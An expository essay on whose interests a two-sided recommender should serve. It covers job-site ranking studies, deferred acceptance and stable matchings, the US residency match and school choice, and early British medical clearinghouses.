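# Whose objective a recommender should serve when both sides of a market are stakeholders

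## Two-sided recommenders and matching markets

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items from a large stock and shows them to a person in ranked order. Many recommenders stand between two groups with a stake in the result, such as job seekers and employers, guests and hosts, or people looking for a partner. Economists call a setting where both sides have to agree a matching market. They have studied such markets since the early 1960s, but have mostly focused on clearinghouses rather than recommenders. A clearinghouse is a central body that collects rankings from everyone and computes who goes where.

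Suppose a bookkeeper visits a job site that shows ten vacancies on its first page. The job the bookkeeper would like best is at a museum that rejects nearly everyone. The employer most likely to make an offer is a haulage firm. The vacancy that earns the site the most money comes from an agency that has paid for promotion. The site can rank vacancies by the bookkeeper's preference, the chance of an offer, or its own revenue, and each ranking gives a different first page.

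Ranking vacancies by what a job seeker wants and ranking them by the chance of being hired can give very different results. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the French public employment service, compared two rankings of the same vacancies. One was based on how well each vacancy fit the seeker's stated criteria, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. The other came from a model trained on past hires and mostly reflects the chance that an application succeeds. On average, the top vacancy on the hiring list ranked 2,027th on the criteria list, and the top vacancy on the criteria list ranked 4,403rd on the hiring list. A seeker who read only the first ten vacancies on each list would find very little overlap. Both scores partly reflect the interests of both sides, though, because a hire needs a willing seeker as well as a willing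 employer, and the criteria score also counts the diplomas and experience that employers ask for.

The platform's revenue can also conflict with job seekers' interests. On LinkedIn, employers bid for places in the search results. Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace* that the employers with most reason to bid high are those whose jobs suit few people. Ranking by bid alone would therefore favour jobs that are wrong for most of the seekers who see them.

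Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, gave the parties names that later work has kept. The consumer receives the recommendations, and the provider supplies or stands behind the recommended item. The operator is the organisation that runs the recommender. These names depend on each party's role. For example, on the Japanese job platform Wantedly Visit, described in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026), recruiters receive lists of candidates, so the recruiter is the consumer and the job seeker is the provider. The recommender's objective is the quantity the operator wants it to maximise, together with any constraints on that quantity.

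### How a recommender works

Nearly every recommender runs the same loop, starting with a score. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender as a function that takes a user, an item and the record of past interactions and returns a number. The recommender sorts the items by that number and shows each user the top few (ten, in the French experiments). The operator then records whether people clicked, applied, replied or got hired, and uses those records to improve the next round of scores.

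Position on the list matters a great deal because people start at the top and stop at some point. Su, Bayoumi and Joachims (2021), in *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets*, note that a common model sets the chance that someone looks at position k to 1/k, so the fourth position gets a quarter of the attention of the first. Whoever orders the list therefore distributes exposure, meaning the consumer attention each provider gets.

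The objective enters this loop at several points, including the choice of what to predict. According to Bied and colleagues' survey of systems, LinkedIn's recommender predicts applications and saved jobs, and Indeed's predicts clicks and applications. The systems that economists have tested with the Danish, Dutch and French employment services are designed to lead to hires. A model trained only on clicks will favour jobs that people click on, whether or not anyone gets them.

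The LinkedIn score is the sum of two terms. The first is the employer's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and the second is the job's predicted relevance to the seeker multiplied by a weight. Someone at the company sets this weight, and so decides how much the seeker's interest counts against the employer's money. The smaller the weight, the more the order follows the bids.

An operator can also change the objective after scoring, as Ute and colleagues did. Their original system multiplied the chance that a company would message a candidate by the chance that the candidate would reply, and sorted candidates by the product. This was meant to maximize the expected number of matches. But they found that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave the platform, while extra matches did little to keep candidates who already had several. So they kept the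 predictions and added a bonus to the score of candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages, if a match was reasonably likely. The bonus shrank as a candidate appeared near the top of more recruiters' lists.

In a four-week test with about 3,000 recruiters in each group, the odds that a candidate would leave were about 4% lower with the bonus. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.128), so it is not yet known whether the bonus keeps people on the site. Swapping one objective for another was easy, however, because a small adjustment produced a different list without changing the prediction model.

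An operator that serves only one side of the market must still choose what to rank by. Bied and colleagues assume that the employment service serves only job seekers, and derive the best ranking from a model of job search. In this model, the value of showing a vacancy is the chance that the seeker applies, times the chance that the application succeeds, times the expected gain from the job to a seeker who thought it worth applying for. Ranking only by how much the seeker likes the job, or only by the chance of being hired, leaves out part of this product. In a trial with 30,973 job seekers in June 2023, a ranking designed to approximate the product and a simpler one that only predicted applications each drew about twice as many applications as the criteria ranking.

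Their model, however, ranks vacancies for each seeker separately, and they deliberately leave out competition between seekers. The recommender can therefore send a hundred people to the same post. Matching theory starts from the constraint that only one of them can get it.

### Matchings, blocking pairs and stability

A market with three seekers and three employers, each with one post, is enough to introduce the main ideas. Call it the chain market. Each participant ranks the other side from best to worst:

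| Seeker | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | X, Y, Z | X | c, b, a |
| b | X, Z, Y | Y | a, c, b |
| c | Y, X, Z | Z | a, b, c |

These rankings are the participants' preferences. In general, a ranking may leave out partners the participant would refuse, but in the chain market everyone prefers any partner to none. Capacity is the number of partners a participant can have, which is one for everybody here but might be a dozen for a hospital or several hundred for a school. A matching is an assignment of participants to partners in which nobody exceeds their capacity. It may leave some people without a job and some posts empty.

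In the matching a–Z, b–X, c–Y, everyone has a job, and b and c have their first choice. But a would rather work for Y than for Z, and Y would rather have a than c, so the two could undo the matching by agreeing to pair up. A blocking pair is two parties, like a and Y, who are not matched to each other but would both prefer to be. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody has a partner they would rather be without.

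### Deferred acceptance

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea of a stable matching and proved that every finite two-sided market has at least one (Khormali and Pesavento, 2026, *Machine Learning-Guided Quota Optimization for Multi-Round Two-Sided Matching*). The result is not obvious, because when a and Y get together in the example, c loses a job and looks for another, and one could imagine the reshuffling going on forever. Gale and Shapley's proof is a procedure for finding a stable matching, called deferred acceptance.

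One side proposes; say the seekers. In each round, every seeker without a held offer proposes to the best employer who has not yet rejected them. Each employer compares the new proposals with the one it already holds, keeps the best, and rejects the others. Keeping a proposal is not accepting it, since the employer may still drop it when a better one arrives. The procedure stops when no seeker has a proposal left to make, and only then do the held proposals become final. In the chain market this takes four rounds:

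| Round | New proposals | Held afterwards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to X, b to X, c to Y | X holds b, Y holds c | a |
| 2 | a to Y | X holds b, Y holds a | c |
| 3 | c to X | X holds c, Y holds a | b |
| 4 | b to Z | X holds c, Y holds a, Z holds b | nobody |

Each rejection sets off the next, and the result is a–Y, b–Z, c–X. If the employers propose instead, X proposes to c while Y and Z both propose to a, who keeps Y. Z then proposes to b, and after two rounds the result is the same. The chain market has only one stable matching, but other markets have several, and in those it matters which side proposes.

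The waiting is essential. If X and Y had accepted for good in round 1, the result would have been the matching that a and Y would break, with b matched to X, c to Y, and a to Z.

The procedure always stops, because no seeker proposes to the same employer twice. Three seekers and three employers can produce at most nine proposals (the chain market needed six). When the procedure stops, no blocking pair is left. If a seeker prefers some employer to the outcome they got, they must already have proposed to that employer, because seekers work down their lists from the top. The employer must have rejected them, either at once or after holding the proposal for a while. An employer rejects a proposal only when it has one it prefers, and it later replaces that one only with one it likes even more. The employer therefore prefers the person it ends up with to this seeker, so the two are not a blocking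 pair.

The condition about unwanted partners is also met, because seekers never propose to an employer they would refuse and employers never hold a proposal from a seeker they would refuse. The same argument applies when employers have more than one post, with an employer that has ten posts holding its ten best proposals.

By contrast, a recommender might show each seeker only their first choice. Seekers a and b both see X, and c sees Y. X takes b, Y takes c, and Z gets no applicants. This leaves a without a job and Z with an empty post, even though a is Z's first choice. The recommender predicted every seeker's taste perfectly but still left two blocking pairs, a with Y and a with Z.

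Showing each seeker their top two would fix this if everyone applied to both. X would choose c, Y would choose a, and Z would choose b, producing the stable matching without a clearinghouse. But the three jobs would receive six applications, three of them sent to X. That is manageable with three employers, but at the scale of a real job site it becomes congestion, the loss that arises when more consumers turn up than a provider can serve or answer.

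### The residency match and school choice

The best-known clearinghouse assigns new doctors in the United States to residencies, the hospital posts in which they train. Applicants and training programmes rank each other and send their lists to the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a private non-profit that began in 1953 at the request of medical students. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes deferred acceptance with applicants proposing. The algorithm takes applicants one at a time instead of in rounds, which does not change the result. In NRMP's terms, a programme "bumps" an applicant when it drops a held match for a better one. Under the rules that NRMP (2015) presented to its users, programmes must offer the post, and applicants must accept it, if they match with a partner they listed.

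The 2026 match included 6,809 programme tracks, with about six or seven posts each on average (NRMP, 2026). According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 53,373 people registered and 48,050 certified a ranking. The match filled 41,482 of 44,344 posts, and 38,354 applicants got a first-year post, about four in five of those who had submitted a list. This left 2,862 posts empty and thousands of applicants unplaced. The match could still be stable, because stability requires only that, for any unplaced applicant and empty post, the applicant or the programme had left the other off their list. The applicants included 1,258 couples, who can link their lists to try to be placed near each other. The proof above doesn't cover linked lists, because it assumes that each applicant's ranking stands on its own.

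School choice uses the same procedure, except that the schools often have no preferences of their own. Families rank schools and send the list to the school district, which runs the assignment. The district orders applicants by priority, a claim to a place that a rule grants for reasons such as living nearby or having a sibling at the school. New York City and Boston adopted deferred acceptance with pupils proposing. In New York, 70,100 eighth graders applied to the city's high schools, 58% received an offer from their first choice, and 82% received one from their top three (Gould, 2026, *Just 3 Black students admitted to NYC's elite Stuyvesant High School*).

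### Assigning and recommending

A job site could, in principle, run deferred acceptance on its predicted scores and show each seeker the employer they are matched with. This would differ from a clearinghouse in several ways, and those differences determine which results of matching theory carry over.

An applicant who certifies a list for the residency match gives up the right to refuse the result, but people are free to ignore a recommender's suggestions. In the French trials, seekers applied to fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they saw. In the June 2023 trial, about four in every ten thousand recommendations from the criteria ranking ended in a hire. Su and colleagues likewise distinguish their ranking method, which leaves everyone free to decide, from a matching procedure, which settles the outcome. Even if an operator works out that b belongs with Z and shows b nothing else,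 b may still apply to X. Whether the final matching is stable therefore depends on both the lists and what people do with them.

The operator also has to predict preferences that a clearinghouse would receive directly, because nobody could rank all 516,776 vacancies in the French data. Su and colleagues see the recommender's job as helping people to form preferences. But behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. Bied and colleagues stress that an application shows only that applying looked worthwhile. A seeker who skips a vacancy may dislike the job, or may love it and see no chance of getting it.

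Khormali and Pesavento tested how well a model could predict matches in sorority recruitment at an American university, where about 100 students seek places in three chapters. The model used registration forms to predict which student would suit which chapter, and scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Deferred acceptance, which uses the rankings that students and chapters submit, reproduced 96.4% of the actual placements in 2025. This comparison favors the rankings, because the official procedure is itself a variant of deferred acceptance and the model had only 282 matched pairs to learn from. Still, a theorem that assumes true rankings guarantees much less when the rankings are predicted this poorly.

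Many recommended items can be shared. Abdollahpouri and colleagues contrast a hit song with a job. Recommending the song to one listener takes nothing from another, while recommending an attractive job to one seeker may worsen another's chances. If X, Y and Z were songs, showing everyone their first choice would be ideal for the listeners. Both a and b would play X, and c would play Y, but the artist behind Z would still have no audience. Any number of people can play the same song, but space at the top of a listener's screen is limited, so there is still a conflict over exposure even though there is none over places. Hosts and restaurants fall in between, because many people can see their rooms and tables but only a few can book them.

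Finally, the residency match runs once a year on a fixed set of participants, while a recommender produces new lists at every visit and learns from the responses. A provider it rarely shows therefore generates little evidence that could correct a low score. The participants also change because, as Burke points out, seekers who get poor recommendations and employers who get poor candidates can move to a competing site. On Wantedly Visit, the candidates with few matches were the most likely to leave. Deferred acceptance takes a, b, c, X, Y and Z as given, but on a job site an employer in Z's position may leave before the next round after hearing from nobody for three months.

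## Whose interests count

When an employer in Z's position leaves a job site, the employer loses a way of hiring, seeker b loses the job that a stable matching would have provided, and the operator may lose a fee. Researchers who study recommenders call all of these parties stakeholders, but the term can mean three different things. A party may have interests that count, so that an outcome is better or worse partly because of how that party fares. It may have a claim, which is a right to certain treatment under some rule. Or it may be able to make others worse off by leaving.

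School places show how much people's interests, claims and power can differ. A child's education matters whether or not any rule favours the child. A child whose sister already attends a school has a claim to a place there, and an only child has no such claim even if the school would do that child more good. Rich parents have the power to leave, since they can move to an area with good schools or pay for a private one, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) point out in *School Choice*. This power does not make their children's education more important, though a district afraid of losing them may act as if it did.

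### Preferences and priorities

In Gale and Shapley's original model, students and colleges rank each other, and both can gain or lose. The residency match fits this model because a hospital has to work with the doctors it gets, so its ranking reflects its own interests. Balinski and Sönmez (1999), in *A tale of two mechanisms*, studied university admission in Turkey, which looks similar, but where test scores determine each college's ranking of applicants. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez then studied American public schools, where state and local laws determine the ranking. In both of these later models, the students have preferences and the places are goods for them to consume. A school's ranking is a list of priorities that does not depend on what the head teacher wants.

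Deferred acceptance handles priorities just as it handles preferences, and stability still applies, but its meaning changes. A blocking pair becomes a case where a pupil prefers another school to their own and has higher priority there than a pupil who got in. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call this justified envy, and it gives only the pupil, not the school, grounds for complaint.

The difference matters when judging whether an outcome could be better. Sönmez's lecture slides, *School Matching*, give an example with two students and two colleges with one place each. Say one college admits on mathematics and the other on languages. Student p scores 6 in mathematics and 8 in languages, but wants the mathematics place. Student q scores 8 in mathematics and 6 in languages, but wants the languages place. The Turkish procedure offers each place to the best scorer in its subject, so q gets mathematics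 and p gets languages, though both would gladly swap.

If the colleges want high scorers, the swap would make both of them worse off. The original outcome is therefore Pareto efficient when their interests count, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. It is wasteful if only the students' interests count. Under this procedure, a student can also do worse by getting higher marks. Had p scored 5 in both subjects, q would have come first for both places and taken languages, leaving mathematics for p.

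Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez count only the pupils' welfare, on the moral ground that a school should not turn a child away over personality or ability. Real schools do have wishes and sometimes act on them. According to Sönmez, New York's high schools could manipulate their rankings of pupils and conceal places before the city adopted deferred acceptance in 2003. A designer has to guard against schools using such power over the result, but having that power does not mean a school's wishes should count.

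A claim such as school priority can also be interpreted in different ways. On one reading that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez consider, priority is an entitlement, and a student with higher priority must be admitted before a student with lower priority. On a milder reading, it is only an opportunity, which students may trade. Students p and q could then exchange their priorities and both get what they want. Two doctors in the residency match could not make such a trade, because a doctor cannot transfer a hospital's preference to someone else.

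A priority order also leaves out the reasons behind it. In *The structure of priority in the school choice problem*, Duddy (2017) imagines three schools with one place each. One pupil lives within walking distance of the best and second-best schools, and two others live near the worst. If the first pupil has a sibling at the best school, giving that pupil the place seems fair. Without the sibling, the pupil still has top priority at both nearby schools, so the standard procedures still guarantee that pupil a place at the best one. But the priority was meant to spare the pupil a long journey, and either nearby school would do that. Duddy suggests several lotteries that would give all three pupils a chance at the best school while keeping the first pupil close to home.

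### A song, a seller, a host and an applicant

A song, like a school place, has no interests, but the musician who made it does, and may depend on it for a living. A school exists for its pupils, which is a good reason to count only their interests. Musicians do not exist for listeners in that way, so counting only listeners' interests needs a separate argument. How much influence musicians gain from being able to leave a service depends mostly on their fame. Many listeners will notice if a star withdraws an album, but an unknown singer who does the same will hardly affect the service.

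Burke suggests that the craft marketplace Etsy might want new sellers to get a reasonable share of recommendations even though few shoppers have bought from them yet. Burke bases this on Etsy's business model, since there may be no law requiring it. New sellers have a real interest in being recommended, but they have a claim to it only if Etsy chooses to grant one.

A host who rents out a room is more like a hospital, because the host decides which guests to accept. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that a recommender can learn a host's preferences from those decisions, just as it learns a guest's from clicks. Some of these preferences may deserve no weight. If a host turns guests away because of their race, the guests' claim to equal treatment overrides the host's preference, however strong.

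A job applicant often has the most at stake and the least power. Anti-discrimination law gives the applicant some claims, but an unemployed person can hardly boycott a large job site. Classing the applicant as a consumer or a provider doesn't help, since the applicant is the provider on Wantedly Visit and the consumer on most job sites. Role and stake are even further apart in Burke's example of Kiva, where people make interest-free loans to small businesses in poor countries. The lenders would be the consumers of any recommendations, but they are in effect donors, and it is the borrowers who need the money.

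### Acting for the consumer

One answer is that a recommender should serve the consumer who reads its list. Consumers rely on it for help with a choice because they cannot inspect everything themselves, and anyone who offers that kind of help ought to pursue the interests of the person they are helping. Providers can protect their own interests by advertising, changing their prices or turning people down. On this view, the recommender should rank items by how much they would benefit the consumer.

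Abdollahpouri and colleagues give a formal condition for a recommender of this kind. If a user's ratings or clicks favour one item over another, the recommender must not score the favoured item lower. A site that moves a new seller up the list to give them a chance breaks this condition.

An agent that serves only job seekers can pay attention to what employers want without counting employers' interests. The ranking that Bied and colleagues derived for job seekers alone includes the chance that an application succeeds, which depends on the employer. The agent needs to know that chance to serve the seeker well.

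Shi and Zhang (2019), in *Your Preference or Mine?*, tested what happens when a dating site takes the other side's preferences into account. They used an American site that had more than a million registered users and had not made personal recommendations before. They randomly assigned users with some history of activity to four groups and gave each user a list of 100 candidates, updated daily. The first group saw people similar to those they had visited or written to. The second saw people similar to those who had approached them, and the third saw people similar to those with whom they had exchanged visits and messages. The control group saw popular members in random order.

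The same model produced all three personalised lists from the same profile features, such as age difference, distance, income and education. Users also knew what kind of list they had from its heading, which was "People you might prefer", "People who might prefer you", a combination of the two, or, for the control group, "System Recommendation".

Shi and Zhang measured what 5,559 men and 5,196 women did in the following week. They counted a conversation as a match when it went back and forth for three rounds. The table gives each group's gain over the control group on a logarithmic scale. The gains in matches are for a given number of messages sent.

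| List based on | Messages, men | Messages, women | Matches, men | Matches, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| The candidates' preferences | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

The three personalised lists did not differ reliably in how many messages they prompted, but lists based on the candidates' preferences, or on both sides', produced more matches than lists based on the user's own (p between 0.02 and 0.05). The gain in matches from the user's own preferences was too small to distinguish from zero. These match figures hold the number of messages constant, so they leave out any matches that came from sending more messages. When those are included, men still gain more from lists based on the candidates' preferences (about 0.022) than from lists based on their own (about 0.010).

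Users who saw "People you might prefer" wrote to the more sought-after candidates on their list, while those who saw "People who might prefer you" wrote to the less sought-after ones. When they searched the site on their own, the two groups behaved alike, so the lists had not lowered users' standards in general.

The headings make these results hard to interpret. A user may have written to someone because the list was better, or because it is encouraging to hear that someone might like you. Shi and Zhang did not test the list and its heading separately. A week is also a short period, and exchanging three rounds of messages is far less than forming a relationship. Men who had searched widely before the experiment responded strongly to "People who might prefer you", while men who had searched narrowly responded more to "People you might prefer", so the best list may depend on the user.

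The experiment supports using the candidates' preferences, but it does not settle whether their interests should count, because predicting who will reply would also help a recommender designed to serve only the user.

### Keeping providers for the consumers' sake

A recommender that serves each consumer separately can still fail consumers as a group, because they depend on the same providers. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which a provider leaves the platform unless it gets a minimum amount of use in each period. One example in the paper has six users and three providers, here called K, L and M. Each provider needs two users per period to stay. Each cell in the table gives a user's provider and how much the user benefits from it. The paper leaves one small quantity unspecified, which is set to 0.1 here.

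| User | Best match now | After M leaves | Matching that keeps M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K, 2 | K, 2 | K, 2 |
| 2 | K, 2 | K, 2 | K, 2 |
| 3 | K, 1.1 | K, 1.1 | L, 0.9 |
| 4 | L, 2 | L, 2 | L, 2 |
| 5 | L, 1.1 | L, 1.1 | M, 0.9 |
| 6 | M, 2 | L, 0 | M, 2 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

Giving everyone their best match yields a total of 10.2 in the first period. But M leaves because it has only one user. User 6 then gets nothing, and the total falls to 8.2 from the second period on. The operator could instead send user 5 to M and user 3 to L, which would otherwise be one user short. Users 3 and 5 would each lose 0.2, but all three providers would stay and the total would be 9.8 in every period. After two periods, this matching is ahead by 19.6 to 18.4.

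The objective here includes only users' welfare. M gets a subsidy because user 6 needs M later, and a provider that users could do without would get none. Mladenov and colleagues compute such matchings by maximising users' total welfare, on the condition that any provider who gets users gets enough to stay. In simulations where a few topics were much more popular than the rest, this kept an average of 42 providers on the platform, against 34 when every user got their best match. Average user welfare rose from −5.68 to −3.40, where zero is the best possible score.

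The model assumes that the operator knows every user's tastes and every provider's threshold, that no new providers arrive, and that existing ones can only stay or leave. A real operator would have to guess which providers are about to leave, and a provider could threaten to leave just to get more exposure.

A recommender that maximizes total welfare may also stop acting as each user's agent. In another example from Mladenov and colleagues, one provider needs ten users and has nine. Moving one more user there keeps the provider on the platform. The nine users gain 0.1 each and the one who moves loses 0.8, so total welfare rises by 0.1. The recommender now acts for consumers as a group, and the user who moved no longer has an agent of their own. Mladenov and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the largest loss that any one user suffers, but someone then has to decide how large the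 penalty should be.

### Adding up both sides' welfare

If a recommender may trade one consumer's loss against another's gain, it is hard to see why it should ignore providers' gains and losses. A match affects both parties, and a benefit to the provider is as real as a benefit to the consumer. Burke notes that on a dating site these are the same people. It would be odd to count a user's happiness only when they are the one receiving recommendations. On this view, the best ranking produces the most welfare for the two sides together.

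Operators can express this as a weighted sum. For a consumer x and an item y,

score(x, y) = αC(x, y) + βP(x, y) + γS(x, y)

where C, P and S are the benefits to the consumer, the provider and the operator, and α, β and γ are weights. Joint welfare in the strict sense sets γ to zero, and a pure consumer's agent sets β to zero as well.

Suppose a job site has three vacancies for a bookkeeper and rates each one from 0 to 10 for the bookkeeper and for the employer. With γ = 0 and α + β = 1, the scores are as follows.

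| Vacancy | Bookkeeper | Employer | Score, α = 0.8 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Clinic | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Haulage firm | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Each of the three weightings puts a different vacancy first. The museum's ranks first when α is above two thirds, the haulage firm's when α is below 0.4, and the clinic's in between. Whoever sets α therefore decides which vacancy ranks first, as does whoever sets the weight in LinkedIn's score.

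The ranking that equal weights produce depends on the units, so equal weights are not neutral. Suppose the site measures employers' utilities from 0 to 20 instead, so that their figures become 4, 12 and 16. The employers' preferences have not changed, but with α still at 0.5, the haulage firm now scores 10, the clinic 9.5 and the museum 6.5, which moves the haulage firm ahead of the clinic. Choices alone cannot show which scale is right, because doubling all of someone's utilities would not change any of their choices, including choices between gambles. Converting both sides to a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem either, because it assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to a person out of work and a firm with one vacancy.

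Su and colleagues avoid the problem by counting matches. Each match adds one to a candidate's total and one to an employer's, so the sum across candidates always equals the sum across employers. The same ranking therefore maximises both sums, whatever positive weights the operator gives the two sides. But every match counts the same, so a job that someone has wanted for years is worth no more than one they would barely accept, and a fifth interview is worth as much as a first. Su and colleagues treat the count as a reasonable stand-in for goals such as low unemployment, and mention that an operator could give less weight to extra matches for the same person.

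*Ethical aspects of multi-stakeholder recommendation systems* concludes that recommenders of this kind follow the methods of neoclassical welfare economics. A defender of joint welfare can reply that people compare gains across persons all the time, as when a doctor decides whom to treat first, and that written weights are at least open to criticism. This is a fair defence of making the comparison, but the operator still chooses the weights for everyone else and has no measurement to check them against.

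### The operator's utility, with both sides free to leave

Burke avoids comparing the two sides directly by maximising the operator's utility, since the operator builds the system. That utility can include anything the operator values, such as commissions, customer satisfaction, compliance with the law or a social mission. A platform needs both sides and either can leave, so an operator that looks after its own interests will have to look after theirs. In the formula, the operator maximises S while keeping C and P at least as high as each side could get by leaving.

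This condition protects people only to the extent that they have alternatives. Suppose a job site can run in two ways that suit employers equally well. The first gives seekers a benefit of 8 and earns the operator 3, and the second gives seekers 3 and earns the operator 4. If seekers would leave only when their benefit fell below 2, the operator would earn more by choosing the second, even though it is worse for them. Seekers with a good alternative would force a better deal, but those who most need the site have the least power to do so.

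The same logic can apply to prices. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe how the booking service OpenTable charges restaurants for each reservation and diners nothing. If diners had to pay, they would make fewer bookings, even if restaurants paid less. Diners get better terms because they are quick to leave, which is not evidence that their interests matter more than the restaurants'.

In practice, people do not all leave at the same threshold, so the operator has a reason to offer more than the minimum. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a platform where viewer numbers grow with viewers' satisfaction, provider numbers grow with providers' exposure, and more providers mean better content. In one of its simulations, always showing viewers the best current match did worse in the long run than showing providers at random,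 because so many providers left. An operator planning for the long run would spread exposure more widely.

But this protection has limits in the same model. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that when growth in every group of providers improves content equally, and the relationships are linear, the best current match is also the best long-run policy. The operator then has no reason to give up viewer satisfaction today for a less popular group. Where the groups differ, it has most reason to help those whose growth adds most to what viewers get, so the argument does not support helping a small seller whose absence nobody would notice.

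Burke could answer that an operator with a social mission would include that seller's welfare in its own utility. That is true of a public employment service, and perhaps of Kiva. But then the mission protects the seller, and the instruction to maximise the operator's utility adds no further protection, since an operator that cared only about consumers or only about revenue could follow it too.

### Consumers' interests within providers' claims

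School choice suggests a different arrangement, in which the recommender pursues one side's welfare within limits set by claims. Consumers come to a recommender for help, so it should aim to serve their interests. But providers sometimes have claims that do not depend on how useful they are to consumers. Burke's example is that jobs at minority-owned businesses should reach well-qualified candidates as often as other jobs do. The recommender should choose the ranking that is best for consumers among those that respect every such claim. If claims were instead counted as benefits and added to the total, a large enough gain to consumers would cancel them. An exposure guarantee, which promises a provider some share of consumers' attention, is one such limit.

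This avoids the problem of units, since nobody has to say how much an employer's gain is worth to a job seeker. It also explains why a provider doesn't gain a stronger claim just by being able to leave or threatening to.

Mladenov and colleagues object that such limits commit the operator to every provider and put consumers second. If their six-user example included a fourth provider whom nobody wants, guaranteeing each provider two users would require eight users. Even with two more users, the operator could meet the guarantees only by sending people to a provider they dislike. An operator that keeps providers only for the users' sake could drop the unwanted one.

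The objection is right about blanket guarantees, but a claim can be narrower than that. Duddy's pupil had a claim to a school within walking distance, which either nearby school would satisfy. A new seller might similarly have a claim to enough exposure for shoppers to find out whether they like the goods. Once shoppers have seen the goods and decided against them, the claim has been met. Stating the reason for a claim shows when it ends, which limits the burden on consumers. Someone also has to decide which reasons are good ones, and the operator of a recommender usually does this alone, without the public process a school board follows.

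The arrangement works less well when the provider has a great deal at stake but no particular claim. On Wantedly Visit, it would make the recruiter's interests the aim and treat the applicant's livelihood only as a possible limit on it. A qualified applicant who appears on no recruiter's list may be out of work even though nobody has discriminated against them or broken a rule. The operator could instead make applicants' welfare the aim and recruiters' claims the limit. An operator who puts one side first needs a reason like the one in school choice, where pupils come first because schools exist to educate them. The fact that recruiters are the ones reading the list is not a reason of that kind.

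## Stability and what it costs

An operator that serves both sides of a market has to decide how much each side's interests count. Stability asks for no such decision, because nobody has to compare a job seeker's gain with an employer's to check for blocking pairs. The usual argument for stability is practical, and predicts that an unstable system will fall apart. It has four premises:

1. The two members of a blocking pair can find each other.
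2. They can make a deal outside the system.
3. They will make that deal, because both of them gain from it.
4. Enough deals of this kind ruin the system for everyone else.

These are claims about how people behave in a particular market, and any of them can be false. The best evidence comes from the hiring of new doctors.

### Early offers in the United States

Before 1952, American hospitals hired interns without a clearinghouse. They competed for good students by making offers before their rivals did, and the offers came earlier and earlier. Economists call this unravelling. *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets* (Roth, 1991) reports that by 1944 hospitals were filling posts two years before the work began.

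The medical schools adopted a later common date in 1945, but this only shifted the problem to the last few days. A student with an offer from a third choice and a place on the waiting list at a second choice would delay answering as long as possible. By the time the student declined the offer, the hospital's next candidate had often accepted a place elsewhere. The organisers kept shortening the time for decisions, and by 1949 they had rejected even 12 hours as too long. Some students accepted an offer and then broke their word when a better one arrived.

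The clearinghouse ended this. Roth showed that its algorithm produced a stable matching from the lists people submitted. Joining was voluntary, but until the mid-1970s about 95% of American medical graduates entered the match and took the post it gave them. Married couples then began to leave, because they wanted two jobs in the same area and the procedure for couples often produced unstable results. A couple could find out with just a few phone calls whether a hospital they preferred would take them.

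This history fits the argument but has other explanations. Any central system might have ended the scramble, and couples might have left for other reasons. A better test would compare clearinghouses that used different rules.

### Seven British schemes

Britain made such a comparison possible by accident. New doctors there usually needed two posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, each under a senior doctor called a consultant. By the 1960s, consultants were promising posts to students early in their clinical training. After a royal commission reported on the problem, more than a dozen regional clearinghouses opened, with rules that varied by region. Roth obtained precise descriptions of seven.

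| Scheme | How it chose matches | Stable? | Fate by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Lowest product of the two rankings first | No | Abandoned about 1981, after two restarts |
| Newcastle, 1967 | Same, with ties broken for students | No | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Consultants' first choices first | No | Abandoned |
| Edinburgh, 1969 | Deferred acceptance | Yes | In use |
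| Cardiff, about 1971 | Deferred acceptance | Yes, with rare exceptions | In use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total of points | No | In use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total of points | No | In use |

The Newcastle rule multiplied the student's ranking of the consultant by the consultant's ranking of the student. Two people who ranked each other first had a product of 1, and the scheme matched them before anyone else. Roth gives an example with six consultants and six students in which one consultant and one student rank each other third, so their product is 9. The consultant ranks another student sixth, but that student ranks the consultant first, so their product is 6. The scheme matches those two, and the consultant and the student who ranked each other third both end up with their sixth choices.

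The health service controlled the posts, so in some regions such a pair could not make their own arrangement afterwards, but they could make one beforehand. A consultant and a student who agreed to put each other first were certain to be matched. Every private agreement made honest participation riskier for everyone else. Suppose a consultant and a student ranked each other fourth, and everyone above them on both lists had already made agreements. They were now each other's best available partners, but the product of their rankings was still 16, and the scheme might give the consultant somebody far down the list. They too had to make a deal in advance. By the last years of the Newcastle scheme, the clearinghouse had become a place to register private deals, and students and consultants listed only a first choice in up to 80% of cases.

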